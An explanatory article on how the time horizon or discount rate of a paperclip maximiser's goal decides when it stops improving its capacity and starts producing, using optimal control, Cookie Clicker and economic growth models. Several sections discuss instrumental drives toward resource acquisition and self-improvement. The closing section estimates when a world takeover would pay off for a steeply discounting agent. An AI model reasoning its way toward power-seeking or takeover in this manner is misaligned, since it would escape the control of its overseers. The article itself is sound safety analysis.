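# Produce now or improve first: how the time horizon of a maximiser's goal changes its plan

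## The choice between producing and improving

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI safety use the example to think through how a very capable system would pursue a goal that leaves out everything people care about. The example also simplifies a decision that firms, savers and governments face about how much to put into results now and how much into becoming able to get more later.

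Suppose the agent owns a single factory. It can make paperclips now, or it can close the factory for an upgrade and make them faster afterwards. Mining more iron or rewriting its own software would also mean giving up some paperclips now for a higher rate later. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how long the higher rate would count towards the agent's goal.

### When an upgrade pays

Let the factory make q paperclips a day. The upgrade closes it for d days and multiplies its daily output by m, and D days remain when the agent has to choose. If the agent runs the factory throughout, it ends with qD paperclips. If it upgrades first, it ends with mq(D − d). The upgrade wins when

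D > dm/(m − 1).

The condition does not depend on q, the size of the factory. The right-hand side equals d + d/(m − 1), where d is the number of days the factory is closed and d/(m − 1) is the number of days the better factory takes to make up the lost output. A 30-day upgrade that doubles daily output therefore increases total output only if more than 60 days remain. If the upgrade adds 10%, more than 330 days must remain. If 30 days or fewer remain, no 30-day upgrade can increase total output, however good it is.

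A factory makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and doubling its output would stop production for 30 days. With 100 days left, running it unchanged yields 100,000 paperclips, while doubling its output first yields 140,000. With 50 days left, the totals are 50,000 and 40,000.

The order also matters. If the agent runs the old factory for some days before upgrading it, each day of delay replaces a day at the new rate with a day at the old one. So if the upgrade is worth doing at all, the agent should do it first and then produce.

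The browser game Cookie Clicker has the same structure: players earn cookies at some rate and can spend them on items that raise the rate. Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, asked how a player should reach a target number of cookies in the least time. Suppose an item costs as much as the player currently earns in d seconds, and multiplies the rate by m. Their condition for buying it is then the same as the factory rule: the player should buy if reaching the target at the current rate would take at least dm/(m − 1) seconds. They also proved that the best strategy always has two phases: buying as fast as possible, then waiting without buying anything.

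A small example shows why the player eventually stops buying. Suppose the player starts at one cookie a second and wants 1,000, and each item always costs 10 cookies and adds one cookie a second. Without purchases, the player needs 1,000 seconds. The best plan is to buy 98 items in about 52 seconds and then wait about 10 more. During the buying, the threshold dm/(m − 1) falls only from 20 seconds to about 10, while the time needed to finish at the current rate falls from 1,000 seconds to about 10. Once the two are equal, buying another item no longer shortens the total time.

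The actual game has no end, so Demaine and colleagues had to add an end condition to define optimal play. The best strategy depended on the condition they chose. When the goal was to reach a certain rate of production instead of a number of cookies, there was no waiting phase, and the player kept buying items until the end.

### Why "maximise paperclips" is incomplete

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". This goal also lacks a time horizon, so it gives no value for D in the rule. It could mean as many paperclips as possible by the end of the month or over the next thousand years. If a 30-day upgrade is available, the first reading calls for producing now and the second for upgrading first.

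Other wordings of the goal specify when paperclips count. In *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the agent a score proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This also makes an early paperclip worth more than a late one, as long as it survives, because it can last longer.

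The two standard ways to specify how the goal values paperclips over time are a time horizon and a discount rate. The time horizon, T, is the period over which results count, so paperclips made after T are worth nothing to the agent. Under a discount rate, r, a paperclip made at time t counts e^(−rt) times as much as one made now. At a discount rate of 1% a day, a paperclip made 69 days from now counts about half as much. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write that discounting serves to avoid infinite totals when an agent may live for ever and to encourage the agent to value present rewards above future ones.

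Marcus Hutter argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a designer who uses discounting still has to pick a horizon, because every form of discounting brings in a time scale of its own. If the designer chooses to count each step's reward 99% as much as the one before, for example, the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his mathematical model of an ideal agent. A fixed lifetime has a different drawback, which is that designers seldom know it in advance, since how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how good its output is. This is a problem for the factory owner, because an agent produces no output while it is busy with upgrades.

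The horizon in an agent's program may differ from the one its owners have in mind. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats this as a source of misalignment, a mismatch between what an agent pursues and what the people it works for want. The people may care about a longer stretch of time than the agent is programmed, or able, to plan for. In one of the paper's examples, where only the horizon changes, an agent with a limited budget still picks a risky action when it plans over 100 steps but no longer does when it plans over 200.

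### Where the question comes from

The origin of the paperclip maximiser is uncertain. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry has at different times credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003 and a message from Yudkowsky to the mailing list of the extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. Bostrom used the example to show what a mistake in setting a goal could lead to. His machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into facilities for manufacturing paperclips, which means it builds productive capacity. Venkat Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* lists what would have to come before most of the paperclips: extraordinary quantities of steel, energy, interplanetary missions, and science and engineering on a vast scale.

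Such pictures rest on the general claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gain resources and abilities. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Stephen Omohundro, 2007) lists efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity as "drives" that self-improving systems would show. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, and counts self-improvement as one. Omohundro gave his reasoning most plainly in a short 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), where he argued that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, will have "better performance forever", and that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals.

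Omohundro's argument for self-improvement depends largely on the benefits lasting "forever". An agent whose goal expires in an hour benefits only for the part of the hour left after it has made the improvement. The argument is sound for an agent whose goal extends far into the future, which seems to be the only kind Omohundro had in mind.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He adds that an agent must weigh the benefits of better technology against the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with what the agent already has. An agent that cannot expand easily may find that investing any of its present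 resources is not worthwhile. A footnote adds that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage investment. The thesis implies that capacity is useful, but it does not specify when an agent should stop acquiring it. For example, a 10% upgrade that takes 30 days is worthwhile with 400 days left but not with 200. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the thesis as it applies to self-improvement.

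A reader commenting on Ben Kuhn's *A critique of effective altruism* (2013) illustrated the stopping problem with a paperclip maximiser that has to choose between making paperclips and developing more efficient ways of gathering resources. Because growth compounds, the second option leads to more paperclips in the long run. But the calculation gives the same result every time the agent repeats it, so an agent that always follows it never makes a paperclip.

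A second reader proposed exponential discounting to solve this. If later paperclips count for less, the agent can settle on a time to stop optimising and start producing. A third replied that discounting was no more of a solution than leaving it out, because either way, whether to wait depends on how fast resources grow. Discounting only changes how fast they must grow to justify waiting.

Discounting does not always stop an agent from postponing production. Suppose a factory makes q units a day, and an upgrade would halt it for d days and then multiply its output by m. If the factory runs for ever and the agent discounts at rate r per day, producing now is worth q/r and upgrading first is worth mqe^(−rd)/r. Upgrading is better when (ln m)/d is greater than r, that is, when the upgrade increases output faster than the agent discounts it. Doubling output in 30 days is growth of about 2.3%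 a day, so an agent that discounts at 3% a day runs the factory and one that discounts at 1% upgrades it. If another 30-day doubling is always available, the agent at 1% faces the same choice after each upgrade and never starts producing.

Bostrom had made a related point about expansion into space. Discounting reduces the present value of resources an agent would gather in the far future, but it also reduces the present cost of collecting them, so expansion may never stop being worthwhile. This holds as long as the gain from each probe outweighs the delay between launch and arrival, which is the same comparison the factory owner makes for one upgrade.

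Another objection from the thread is that a decision procedure's bad behaviour under some goal doesn't justify choosing a different goal. If the agent cares as much about a paperclip in a million years as about one today, adding a discount rate to get it working changes its values instead of helping it pursue the ones it had.

The problem the first reader described, though, belongs to goals without an end. If the agent has a deadline, the result of the calculation eventually changes, because D shrinks while the agent upgrades and at some point falls below dm/(m − 1). In a separate discussion, a commenter using the name Gerardus Mercator suggested another way for growth to end. Replying to the claim that an AI with any goal would seek power eternally, he expected it to watch its situation and start putting energy into its goal once it felt safe enough. He may be right, but safety alone would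 not be a reason to stop growing if more growth would still lead to more paperclips and the goal did not depend on when they were made.

### The simple model and its assumptions

In the factory example, the agent could upgrade only once and could not split its capacity between producing and improving. The standard model drops both restrictions. Capacity, x, is the number of paperclips the agent could make per unit of time if it did nothing else. Reinvestment, u, is the share of capacity, between 0 and 1, used to raise capacity, and k is the growth rate of capacity when u is 1. Capacity then rises at the rate x' = kux, and the agent uses the rest to produce an output of (1 − u)x. An agent that reinvests everything doubles its capacity every (ln 2)/k days, so the 30-day doubling corresponds to a k of about 0.023 per day. A plan is a choice of u for every moment up to T, and the best plan has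 the largest total output, discounted if the goal includes discounting.

The model greatly simplifies self-improvement, meaning reinvestment in the agent's own abilities, by treating it just like buying machines. It assumes that doubling the spending doubles the gain, that a better algorithm is one more way to raise x, and that research projects never fail. It also assumes that the agent knows k beforehand and that k stays constant however large x becomes.

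The goal is linear in paperclips, so the billionth counts as much as the first. This fits the idea of a maximiser and keeps the arithmetic easy, since the agent has no reason to prefer a steady supply to making none for a long time and then many at once. The agent also values a gamble exactly as much as getting the gamble's average number of paperclips for certain. An agent that had enough after the first million would plan differently.

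Finally, the model assumes that no one switches the agent off, competes with it for iron or takes its factory while it is closed for improvements. Bostrom conceded that the possible existence of other powerful agents complicates the reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody yet fully understood. Interference might even come from inside. Arun imagines a paperclip civilisation of many machines with no central authority to enforce the goal. One machine puts slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips, and its copies come to outnumber the rest. In the model's terms, selection raises u whatever the best plan would have been, until the machines make almost no paperclips.

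## The best plan when the goal has a fixed deadline

Suppose the agent in the simple model wants to make as many paperclips as possible by a deadline T, and does not care when before T it makes them. As before, it chooses the reinvested share u at every moment, with x' = kux and an output of (1 − u)x.

This is a standard exercise in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time towards the best result. *Notes on Optimal Control Theory* (Calogero, 2020) presents it as a problem of business strategy. A factory can sell its product at a constant price or use it to expand, and the owner wants the highest total sales by a fixed date. The same equations describe a fleet of robots on Mars that can copy themselves or build habitats, and biologists use a closely related model for insect colonies, which raise workers first and queens later.

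The best plan is to reinvest everything until 1/k before the deadline T, where k is the growth rate, and then only produce. If T is shorter than 1/k, the agent never reinvests. The best strategy in Cookie Clicker follows the same pattern. Calogero fixes the growth rate at 1, so in his version the switch comes at T − 1. Measuring time in units of 1/k turns this into T − 1/k for any other growth rate.

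### Why the switch comes 1/k before the deadline

The switch time can be found without calculus. If the agent gives up one paperclip and uses that capacity for growth, it gains k units of capacity, each of which can make one paperclip per unit of time until the deadline. With time s left, the new capacity can therefore make ks paperclips, so growth is the better choice if s is greater than 1/k.

With a growth rate of 0.5 a year, for example, giving up one paperclip now adds enough capacity to make half a paperclip a year, so the agent needs two years to make up the loss. It gets one and a half paperclips in return if three years are left, but only half a paperclip if one year is left.

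The comparison assumes that the agent uses the new capacity only for production. If there is plenty of time, the agent can do better by using it to build still more capacity, which makes reinvesting even more attractive than in the comparison. Close to the deadline this doesn't help, because anything built with the new capacity would have even less time to make up for the production given up to build it.

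A single 30-day upgrade that doubles capacity is worthwhile only if more than 60 days remain. In the continuous model, an agent whose capacity grows at the same speed keeps reinvesting until about 43 days before the deadline. It can reinvest closer to the deadline because every hour of reinvestment raises capacity at once and it can stop at any time, while a factory closed for an upgrade gains nothing until the upgrade is complete. If the agent could split the doubling into one-day upgrades with the same overall growth, each would be worthwhile only if more than about 44 days remained.

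### A factory with a growth rate of 0.5

If a factory can make 1,000 paperclips a year and k is 0.5 per year, 1/k is two years. When T is longer than 1/k, capacity grows to x(0)e^(kT − 1) by the switch. The agent then produces at that rate for the remaining 1/k, for a total of x(0)e^(kT − 1)/k.

| Deadline | Switch | Yearly output after the switch | Best total | Total without reinvestment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
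| 2 years | produce from the start | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 years | year 3 | about 4,480 | about 8,960 | 5,000 |
| 10 years | year 8 | about 54,600 | about 109,200 | 10,000 |

The production phase is two years long in every row. When the deadline moves from five years to ten, all five extra years go into growth. Each additional year multiplies the total by about 1.65, but an agent with a distant deadline also spends nearly all its time without making anything. With 100 years to go, it would make no paperclips for the first 98. (The model would then have the factory grow by a factor of about 10^21, which no real factory could do.)

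As with a single upgrade, the size of the factory has no effect on the timing.

Switching a year too early or too late reduces output, and switching late reduces it more. With the ten-year deadline, switching at year 7 gives about 99,300 paperclips and switching at year 9 gives about 90,000. Compared with switching at year 8, the early agent has 39% less capacity but 50% more time to use it, while the late agent has 65% more capacity but half the time. An agent that never switches builds a huge factory but makes no paperclips.

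The order of the phases matters far more. If the agent produces for two years and then reinvests for eight, it divides its time exactly as in the best plan but ends with 2,000 paperclips instead of 109,200. Doing some of both throughout is also much worse than reinvesting first and then producing. Among plans that keep u constant for all ten years, the best reinvests about 73% of capacity and yields about 27,700 paperclips, a quarter of the best plan's total.

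### Pontryagin's maximum principle

A more complicated plan than those compared so far might do better, perhaps one that alternates between producing and reinvesting. The usual way to check is with Pontryagin's maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956. It replaces the choice of a whole plan with a separate choice at each moment.

The agent needs to know what capacity is worth at each moment. The shadow value, p, is the number of paperclips that one more unit of capacity at time t would add to the final total. *A Brief Introduction to Optimal Control* (Kohn, 2009) derives it by treating the growth equation as a constraint on the plan. A common way to handle a constraint in an optimisation problem is to add a penalty for breaking it, scaled by a Lagrange multiplier. Since the growth equation has to hold at every moment, the multiplier is a function of time,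 and it equals the shadow value.

With this price, the agent can add up what it gets from each moment. The sum is called the Hamiltonian:

H = (1 − u)x + pkux.

Here (1 − u)x is current output and kux is the rate at which capacity grows. Multiplying that growth by p converts it into the paperclips it will eventually lead to. On the best plan, u has to make H as large as possible at every moment, given x and p. The shadow value itself has to follow the equation

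p' = −∂H/∂x = −[(1 − u) + pku],

and it has to end at p(T) = 0, because capacity at the deadline has no time left to make anything. If the goal also gave some value to the factory left standing at T, p would end at that value instead and the switch would come later.

Rearranging the Hamiltonian gives

H = x + (kp − 1)ux.

Capacity is always positive, so the best u depends only on the sign of kp − 1. If kp is greater than 1, H rises with u, so the agent should set u to 1. If kp is less than 1, it should set u to 0. In the example, where k is 0.5, the agent should reinvest everything as long as another unit of capacity is worth more than two paperclips.

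The agent knows its capacity at the start, but it knows the shadow value, p, only at the deadline, so it has to find earlier values of p by working backwards.

Just before T, p is close to zero, so kp is less than 1 and the agent only produces. With u = 0, the equation for the shadow value becomes p' = −1, which gives p = T − t. A unit of capacity is worth as many paperclips as it can make in the time left. This value is higher further from the deadline, and equals 1/k at t = T − 1/k. If T is less than 1/k, p never reaches 1/k and the agent produces from the start.

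Before T − 1/k, p is above 1/k and the agent reinvests everything. With u = 1, the equation is p' = −kp, and its solution is

p = (1/k)e^(k(T − 1/k − t)).

This keeps rising as t gets earlier, so p never returns to 1/k and there is no earlier production phase. With the ten-year deadline, a unit of capacity is worth one paperclip at year 9, two at year 8, about nine at year 5 and about 109 at the start.

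At the switch itself, kp equals 1 and H is the same for every u, so the agent is indifferent between production and reinvestment. Calogero shows that this indifference lasts only for an instant. For kp to stay at 1, p would have to be constant, but when kp = 1 the equation for the shadow value gives p' = −1, whatever u is. There is therefore no period in which the agent could mix production and reinvestment without losing anything.

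Calogero also notes that H stays constant from the start to the deadline. During the production phase, H equals the factory's output, about 54,600 paperclips a year in the ten-year example. The best total rises at the same rate as the deadline is extended, so one extra day adds about 150 paperclips.

### Checking that no other plan does better

The maximum principle gives conditions that the best plan must meet, but other plans can meet them too, so the solution still needs a check. Kohn describes a general check, called a verification argument, which puts an upper limit on what any plan could achieve.

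For the factory, the argument starts from the guess that capacity x at time t is worth px paperclips. Whatever plan the agent follows, its current output plus the rate at which px changes comes to

x[(1 − u) + pku + p'].

The shadow value falls at exactly the rate that makes this zero for the best choice of u, and therefore zero or negative for every other choice. Over the whole period, then, the agent cannot make more paperclips than the amount by which px declines. Since px starts at p(0)x(0) and ends at zero, no plan can make more than p(0)x(0) paperclips. In the ten-year example, the limit is about 109.2 × 1,000, or 109,200 paperclips, and the plan that switches at year 8 reaches it.

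Calogero reaches the same conclusion using a condition from the economist Kenneth Arrow. The more common test requires H to be concave in x and u together, which roughly means that it has no upward bends. The factory problem fails this test because x and u multiply each other. Arrow's condition only requires H to be concave in x after the agent has chosen the best u. The factory problem meets this condition because H is then proportional to x.

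### What makes the switch abrupt

Control theorists call a plan that always uses an extreme setting a bang-bang plan. The agent follows one here because its goal and its technology are both linear in u. Moving another 1% of capacity from production to growth reduces paperclip output by the same amount and increases growth by the same amount, however much the agent has already moved. So if moving 1% is worthwhile, moving all the capacity is too.

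Linearity in u doesn't by itself guarantee that the best plan always sets u to one of its limits. Calogero gives the example of an engineer building a road over a mountain. The road's steepness is limited, and the cost depends on the squared gap between the road and the ground. The engineer chooses the slope, which enters the Hamiltonian linearly. But where the ground is gentle enough, the best road follows it, with slopes anywhere between the two limits. On those stretches the engineer's shadow value stays at zero, so the slope doesn't affect H, and optimising H doesn't determine the slope. The factory's shadow value is at its critical level only for an instant, so the agent's plan has no such stretch.

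The model also lets the agent switch its whole capacity from growth to paperclips at once. Real machinery is often less flexible, since a machine that makes machine tools can't bend wire into paperclips. Calogero analyses a model with two sectors, one making investment goods and the other consumer goods. The planner chooses which sector receives the new investment goods, aiming to maximise the total output of consumer goods by T.

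With time s left, one unit of paperclip-making capacity is worth s paperclips. One unit of machine-making capacity adds k units of paperclip-making capacity per unit of time, and these have s/2 left to run on average, so it is worth ks²/2 paperclips. The two values are equal when s is 2/k, so the agent should build up its machine-making sector until 2/k before the deadline, then put all new machines into making paperclips. If k is 0.5 and the deadline is ten years away, it switches at year 6 instead of year 8. Investment still changes abruptly, but paperclip output now climbs steadily from year 6 to the deadline instead of jumping.

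### Diminishing returns to output

An agent might care less about each extra paperclip the more it is already making at that moment. Kohn solves a problem of this kind for a person who lives on savings that earn interest at rate r. Spending at a rate c gives the person satisfaction c^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. If the person doesn't discount the future, the best plan is to spend something from the beginning and let spending grow exponentially at the rate r/(1 − γ). With 5% interest and a γ of 1/2, spending grows at 10% a year. As γ approaches 1, the diminishing returns disappear, the growth rate becomes enormous, and nearly all the spending moves to the end, as in the abrupt plan.

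The factory owner's case differs from the savers' in one respect. Savers can spend their savings, but the agent can't turn its factory back into paperclips. Suppose the agent values its rate of output by the square root of that rate, and again has ten years, a k of 0.5 and an initial capacity of 1,000. Its best plan starts with an output of only about nine paperclips a year, less than 1% of capacity. Output then multiplies by about 2.7 each year until year 8, when it reaches the factory's full capacity of about 27,600 and stays there until the deadline. The agent still stops reinvesting two years before the end. Output is constant from then on, so a paperclip given up counts the same as one gained later, and the break-even point is the same as before. The agent makes about 82,600 paperclips in all, fewer than the 109,200 it could have made, because it prefers a steadier flow.

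The effect of diminishing returns depends on what they apply to. If the agent values each extra paperclip in the final total less than the last, its plan doesn't change, because the plan that maximises the total also maximises the square root of the total. An agent that knows its growth rate for certain would still make nothing until 1/k before the deadline.

When faster production costs more per unit, the best plan also spreads output over time. In another of Calogero's problems, a firm has to deliver an order by a fixed date. Each unit costs more the faster the firm produces, and the firm also pays to store finished units. If it has plenty of time, the cheapest plan is to wait, then start slowly and increase production at a steady rate until the delivery date. Making the whole order on the last day would save on storage, but working at that speed would make each unit very expensive.

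### Diminishing returns to reinvestment

Returns can also diminish on the investment side, for example if the agent uses its best ideas for improving the factory first. In a small example in Calogero, equipment produces at a rate x, and expanding it at a rate u costs u², where u is a speed of expansion, not a share of capacity. Over one unit of time, the best expansion rate at time t is (1 − t)/2. This rate falls in a straight line to zero at the deadline, with no abrupt switch.

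The factory model behaves similarly if capacity grows at the rate k√u·x instead of kux. Reinvesting everything still gives a growth rate of k, but reinvesting just 1% of capacity gives a tenth of that rate. By the maximum principle, the agent should reinvest everything until π/(2k) before the deadline, which is about 3.1 years when k is 0.5. After that, the reinvested share is tan²(k(T − t)/2). It is about 87% with three years left, 30% with two years left and 7% with one year left, and it reaches zero only at the deadline. This agent starts making paperclips more than a year earlier than the one in the linear model, but keeps improving its factory for two years after the other has stopped. It does so because, even near the deadline, a little reinvestment adds more paperclips than it gives up.

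## How different wordings of the goal change the best plan

Suppose a factory can make 1,000 paperclips a year and has a growth rate k of 0.5. If its owner wants as many paperclips as possible by a deadline, the factory should switch from growth to production two years before that date. Other instructions lead to different plans for the same factory.

Most of these plans follow from the same comparison as before, between a paperclip now and the k units of capacity the agent gains by giving it up. The wording of the goal determines how much the paperclip and the capacity are each worth.

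### As many paperclips as possible now

"Now" has to cover some stretch of time, because no factory makes anything in an instant. If the horizon is zero, every plan scores the same. A forum commenter said that an AI with such a horizon never does anything.

Suppose the owner means the next month. If the agent gives up one paperclip on the first day to add capacity, the extra capacity makes only about 0.04 paperclips by the end of the month. The agent should therefore produce at once, which yields about 83 paperclips. Producing at once is also the best plan for any other horizon shorter than 1/k, or two years. If the owner repeats the one-month instruction every month for ten years, the agent ends with 10,000 paperclips, while an agent given a ten-year deadline from the start could make 109,200.

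Whether a horizon is short depends on the growth rate, k. A factory that can grow at a rate of k = 0.05 a year should produce from the start even if the deadline is 20 years away. For an agent that can double its capacity every day, 1/k is about 1.4 days, so if the deadline is a week away, it should spend the first five and a half days growing.

### Paperclips count for each year they exist

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser values a paperclip in proportion to how long it lasts. Suppose the factory's owner does too, but counts only the time before the ten-year deadline, and that no paperclip breaks. A paperclip made after three years then counts seven times as much as one made after nine, because it exists for seven years before the deadline instead of one.

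With time s left, a new paperclip counts s. A unit of capacity can make s paperclips before the deadline, and they last s/2 on average, so the unit is worth s²/2. The agent should reinvest while ks²/2 exceeds s, which is until 2/k before the deadline. The production phase is twice as long as under the plain deadline, so the factory switches to production at year 6 instead of year 8.

Switching at year 6 yields about 80,300 paperclips and about 160,700 paperclip-years. Switching at year 8 yields more paperclips, about 109,200, but they last only a year on average, so the total is about 109,200 paperclip-years.

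Despite such a strong preference for early paperclips, the agent makes none for six years, because a paperclip from year 2 counts only twice as much as one from year 6, while capacity grows more than sevenfold in those four years. The production phase stays the same length with a longer horizon. Yudkowsky's agent, which counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, would still make all of them in the last four years if its capacity could keep growing at the same rate.

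The result also depends on how durable the paperclips are. If they rust away at a constant rate and last two years on average, the best production phase is about 3.2 years. The faster they rust, the closer the best production phase gets to two years, as it is with the plain deadline, because an early paperclip then lasts only a little longer than a late one.

### A fixed number as soon as possible

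Suppose a customer orders N paperclips and wants them as soon as possible. If the agent grows to a capacity X and then produces, growing takes ln(X/x(0))/k and producing takes N/X. Each further unit of capacity adds 1/(kX) to the growing time and takes about N/X² off the producing time. These are equal when X = kN. The agent should therefore grow until its capacity is kN and then produce, which always takes 1/k. In total it needs

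(1/k)(ln(kN/x(0)) + 1).

To make 100,000 paperclips, the factory grows for about 7.8 years, until it can make 50,000 a year, and then produces for two years. It finishes after about 9.8 years, compared with 100 years without reinvestment.

No other plan is faster, because the largest total possible by a plain deadline reaches N at exactly this time. The goal of producing N as soon as possible therefore leads to the same plan as the goal of producing as much as possible by a deadline.

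The time needed grows much more slowly than the size of the order. A million paperclips take about 14.4 years and a billion about 28.2, since each tenfold increase adds 4.6 years of growth. Orders of 2,000 or fewer are too small for reinvestment to help.

Without the words "as soon as possible", the goal is just to make 100,000 paperclips at some point, and every plan that eventually makes them is equally good. The agent could start today or grow for a century first.

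*Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026) combines a target with a deadline. An investor wants to reach her goal as soon as possible or, if she can't reach it by a fixed date, to fund as much of it as she can by then. Suppose the factory has an order for 100,000 paperclips on these terms. With ten years, it can fill the order, so it switches from improving to producing at year 7.8. With eight years, it can't, so it follows the plan for a plain deadline, switches at year 6 and delivers about 40,200.

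The factory's case is known from the start, but the investor's returns are uncertain, so her plan also depends on her attitude to uncertainty about when she will reach the goal. "As soon as possible" can then mean different things. Suppose that reaching the goal after t years is worth e^(−rt) to her, with r equal to 0.1 a year. Reaching it in exactly ten years is worth 0.37, while an even chance of five or fifteen years is worth 0.41, so she prefers the gamble. Someone who wanted the shortest average time would be indifferent, because both options average ten years.

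### A given rate of output as soon as possible

If the owner wants the factory to reach an output of 50,000 paperclips a year as soon as possible, the agent should reinvest everything until capacity reaches that level, because producing earlier would delay it. The growth phase takes about 7.8 years, the same as for an order of 100,000 paperclips. The agent then has to produce at the required rate for a moment to meet the goal, but has no reason under that goal to continue.

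Economists have studied goals of this kind for whole economies. In *Optimal paths of capital accumulation under the minimum time objective*, Kurz (1965) used Pontryagin's maximum principle to find how a planner can most quickly bring a two-sector economy to the von Neumann path, along which all sectors grow together at the highest rate they can sustain.

### Cookie Clicker

The factory can grow by any small amount, but a player of Cookie Clicker has to buy whole items. Demaine and colleagues solved the game for a player who wants M cookies in the least time. Let G be the number of cookies the player earns per second, y the price of an item and x the number of cookies per second it adds. (In this part, x is not capacity.)

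The proof that a buying phase comes first and a waiting phase second starts by comparing two orders of buying and waiting. Suppose a player can afford an item but waits t seconds before buying it. Buying it at once and then waiting t seconds gives the same result plus xt extra cookies, where x is the number of cookies per second the item adds. So a player who is going to buy an item should buy it as soon as possible. After each purchase the player has no cookies left and has to decide whether to save for another item or for the target.

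Saving for the target takes M/G seconds, and buying one more item first takes y/G + M/(G + x). In these terms, the earlier rule is to buy if

M/y ≥ 1 + G/x.

Once this condition fails, it fails for every later purchase too, because G has risen and the price has not fallen. Dropping each of these purchases from a plan, starting with the last and working backwards, makes the plan faster.

The condition rearranges to G ≤ (x/y)M − x. A player who spends everything on items raises G at the rate x/y, so x/y corresponds to the factory's k. The player should stop buying items when G reaches about kM − x, which is the factory's stopping point minus the gain from one item.

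For an item with a fixed price, the best plan takes about (y/x)(ln(M/y) + 1) seconds if the player starts at one cookie a second. When x is also 1, this is the factory's formula. In the earlier example, with a target of 1,000 cookies and items that cost 10, the formula gives about 56 seconds instead of 62 because it replaces a sum over individual purchases with a logarithm.

In the real game, prices rise by 15% with each purchase, so the player in the example should buy only 14 items, which takes about 60 seconds, and then wait about 67 seconds. Waiting takes up about half of the total time, compared with a sixth at fixed prices.

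The game is harder when the player can choose between several items. Demaine and colleagues write that most people buy the item with the highest gain per cookie spent, and they give an example where this is a poor strategy. The target is 10,000 cookies. One item costs 10 and adds one cookie a second, while another costs 9,999 and adds 10,000. Each item's price doubles every time the player buys it. The expensive item adds ten times as much per cookie spent, but a player who starts at one cookie a second would have to save for almost three hours to buy it. Buying seven of the cheap items and then waiting reaches the target in about 25 minutes.

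A better measure is y/x + y/G, which adds the time needed to save for the item at the current rate. A player who always buys the item with the lowest score comes close to the best time, and the relative difference shrinks as the target grows.

Finding the exact best order can be very hard. Demaine and colleagues proved that several versions of the problem are NP-hard, including the race to a given rate of production with several items whose prices rise. A fast method for solving any of these versions would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

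The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes an item whose price equals the number and whose gain is proportional to it. The player can reach the target rate in time only by buying items whose prices add up to exactly half the total, which solves the original problem.

The race to M cookies is also NP-hard if the player starts with some cookies or if income arrives in separate steps. For a player who starts with none and earns continuously, NP-hardness is only a conjecture. The hard part is choosing which items to buy and in what order. Deciding when to stop buying is simple, because the player only has to check the condition for each item.

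### Later paperclips count for less

Now suppose that the factory has its ten-year deadline again, but the agent discounts at a rate r. With time s left, a unit of capacity is no longer worth s paperclips, because the later ones count for less. It is worth (1 − e^(−rs))/r. The agent should start producing when k times this value has fallen to 1, which is when the time left is

−ln(1 − r/k)/r.

When the discount rate r is very small, the production phase lasts close to 1/k, as it does with a plain deadline. A higher r lengthens it, slowly at first. At a discount rate of 0.1 a year, the phase lasts 2.2 years instead of two. At 0.25, when a paperclip a year from now counts 78% as much as one today, it lasts 2.8 years, and the factory makes about 102,900 paperclips in all. At 0.45, it lasts 5.1 years, and the total is about 58,800.

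As r approaches k, the production phase lengthens without limit. With a ten-year deadline, it fills all ten years once r reaches about 0.497. If r is at least k, the agent never reinvests, however distant the deadline, because the k units of capacity gained by giving up one paperclip could never make up for it, even if they ran for ever.

Huong (2020), in *Optimal Economic Growth Problems with High Values of Total Factor Productivity*, proved a more general version of this result for an economy that divides its output between consumption and investment. Earlier work had solved the case in which growth is too slow to make investment worthwhile. The conjecture for faster growth was that the economy should always invest everything at first and switch later, at a time that depends on the rates of growth and discounting. Huong showed that this is only partly true, because if the planning period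 is shorter than the production phase in the formula, the economy should never invest, however productive it is.

Huong's model also includes a growing labour force, which reduces capital per worker at a rate σ. This has the same effect as wear and tear on the factory, and the formula still holds with r + σ in place of r. If the factory loses 10% of its capacity a year and the agent discounts at 15%, it should produce for the last 2.8 years, just as if it discounted at 25% and nothing wore out. Wear and discounting both make reinvestment less attractive because new capacity contributes less and less as time passes.

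The proof differs from the verification argument for the plain deadline. Huong had shown in *Solution Existence Theorems for Finite Horizon Optimal Economic Growth Problems* (2020) that a best plan exists. The maximum principle then rules out all plans but one, so the remaining plan must be the best.

Huong doesn't resolve the case in which growth exactly equals r + σ, but the verification argument does. With any finite amount of time left, new capacity is worth slightly less than the output given up to build it, so the economy should never invest.

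### Could a short half-life make an AI safer?

A LessWrong user called EulersApprentice proposed steep discounting as a way of testing AI prototypes safely. Designers would give the AI a short half-life of utility, the time after which a result counts half as much, and lengthen it as they became more confident in the system. A paperclip maximiser of this kind might predict that a ten-minute phone call would start a scheme to take over the world, yielding octillions of paperclips in half a year. But it wouldn't make the call, because its goal would give so little weight to results six months away.

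EulersApprentice estimated that taking over the world would be worth a factor of roughly 10^30 to such an agent, based on the amount of matter on Earth. This is about 2^100, so the agent would not attempt a takeover that took more than 100 half-lives. With a half-life of one second, a takeover would be worthwhile only if it took less than two minutes.

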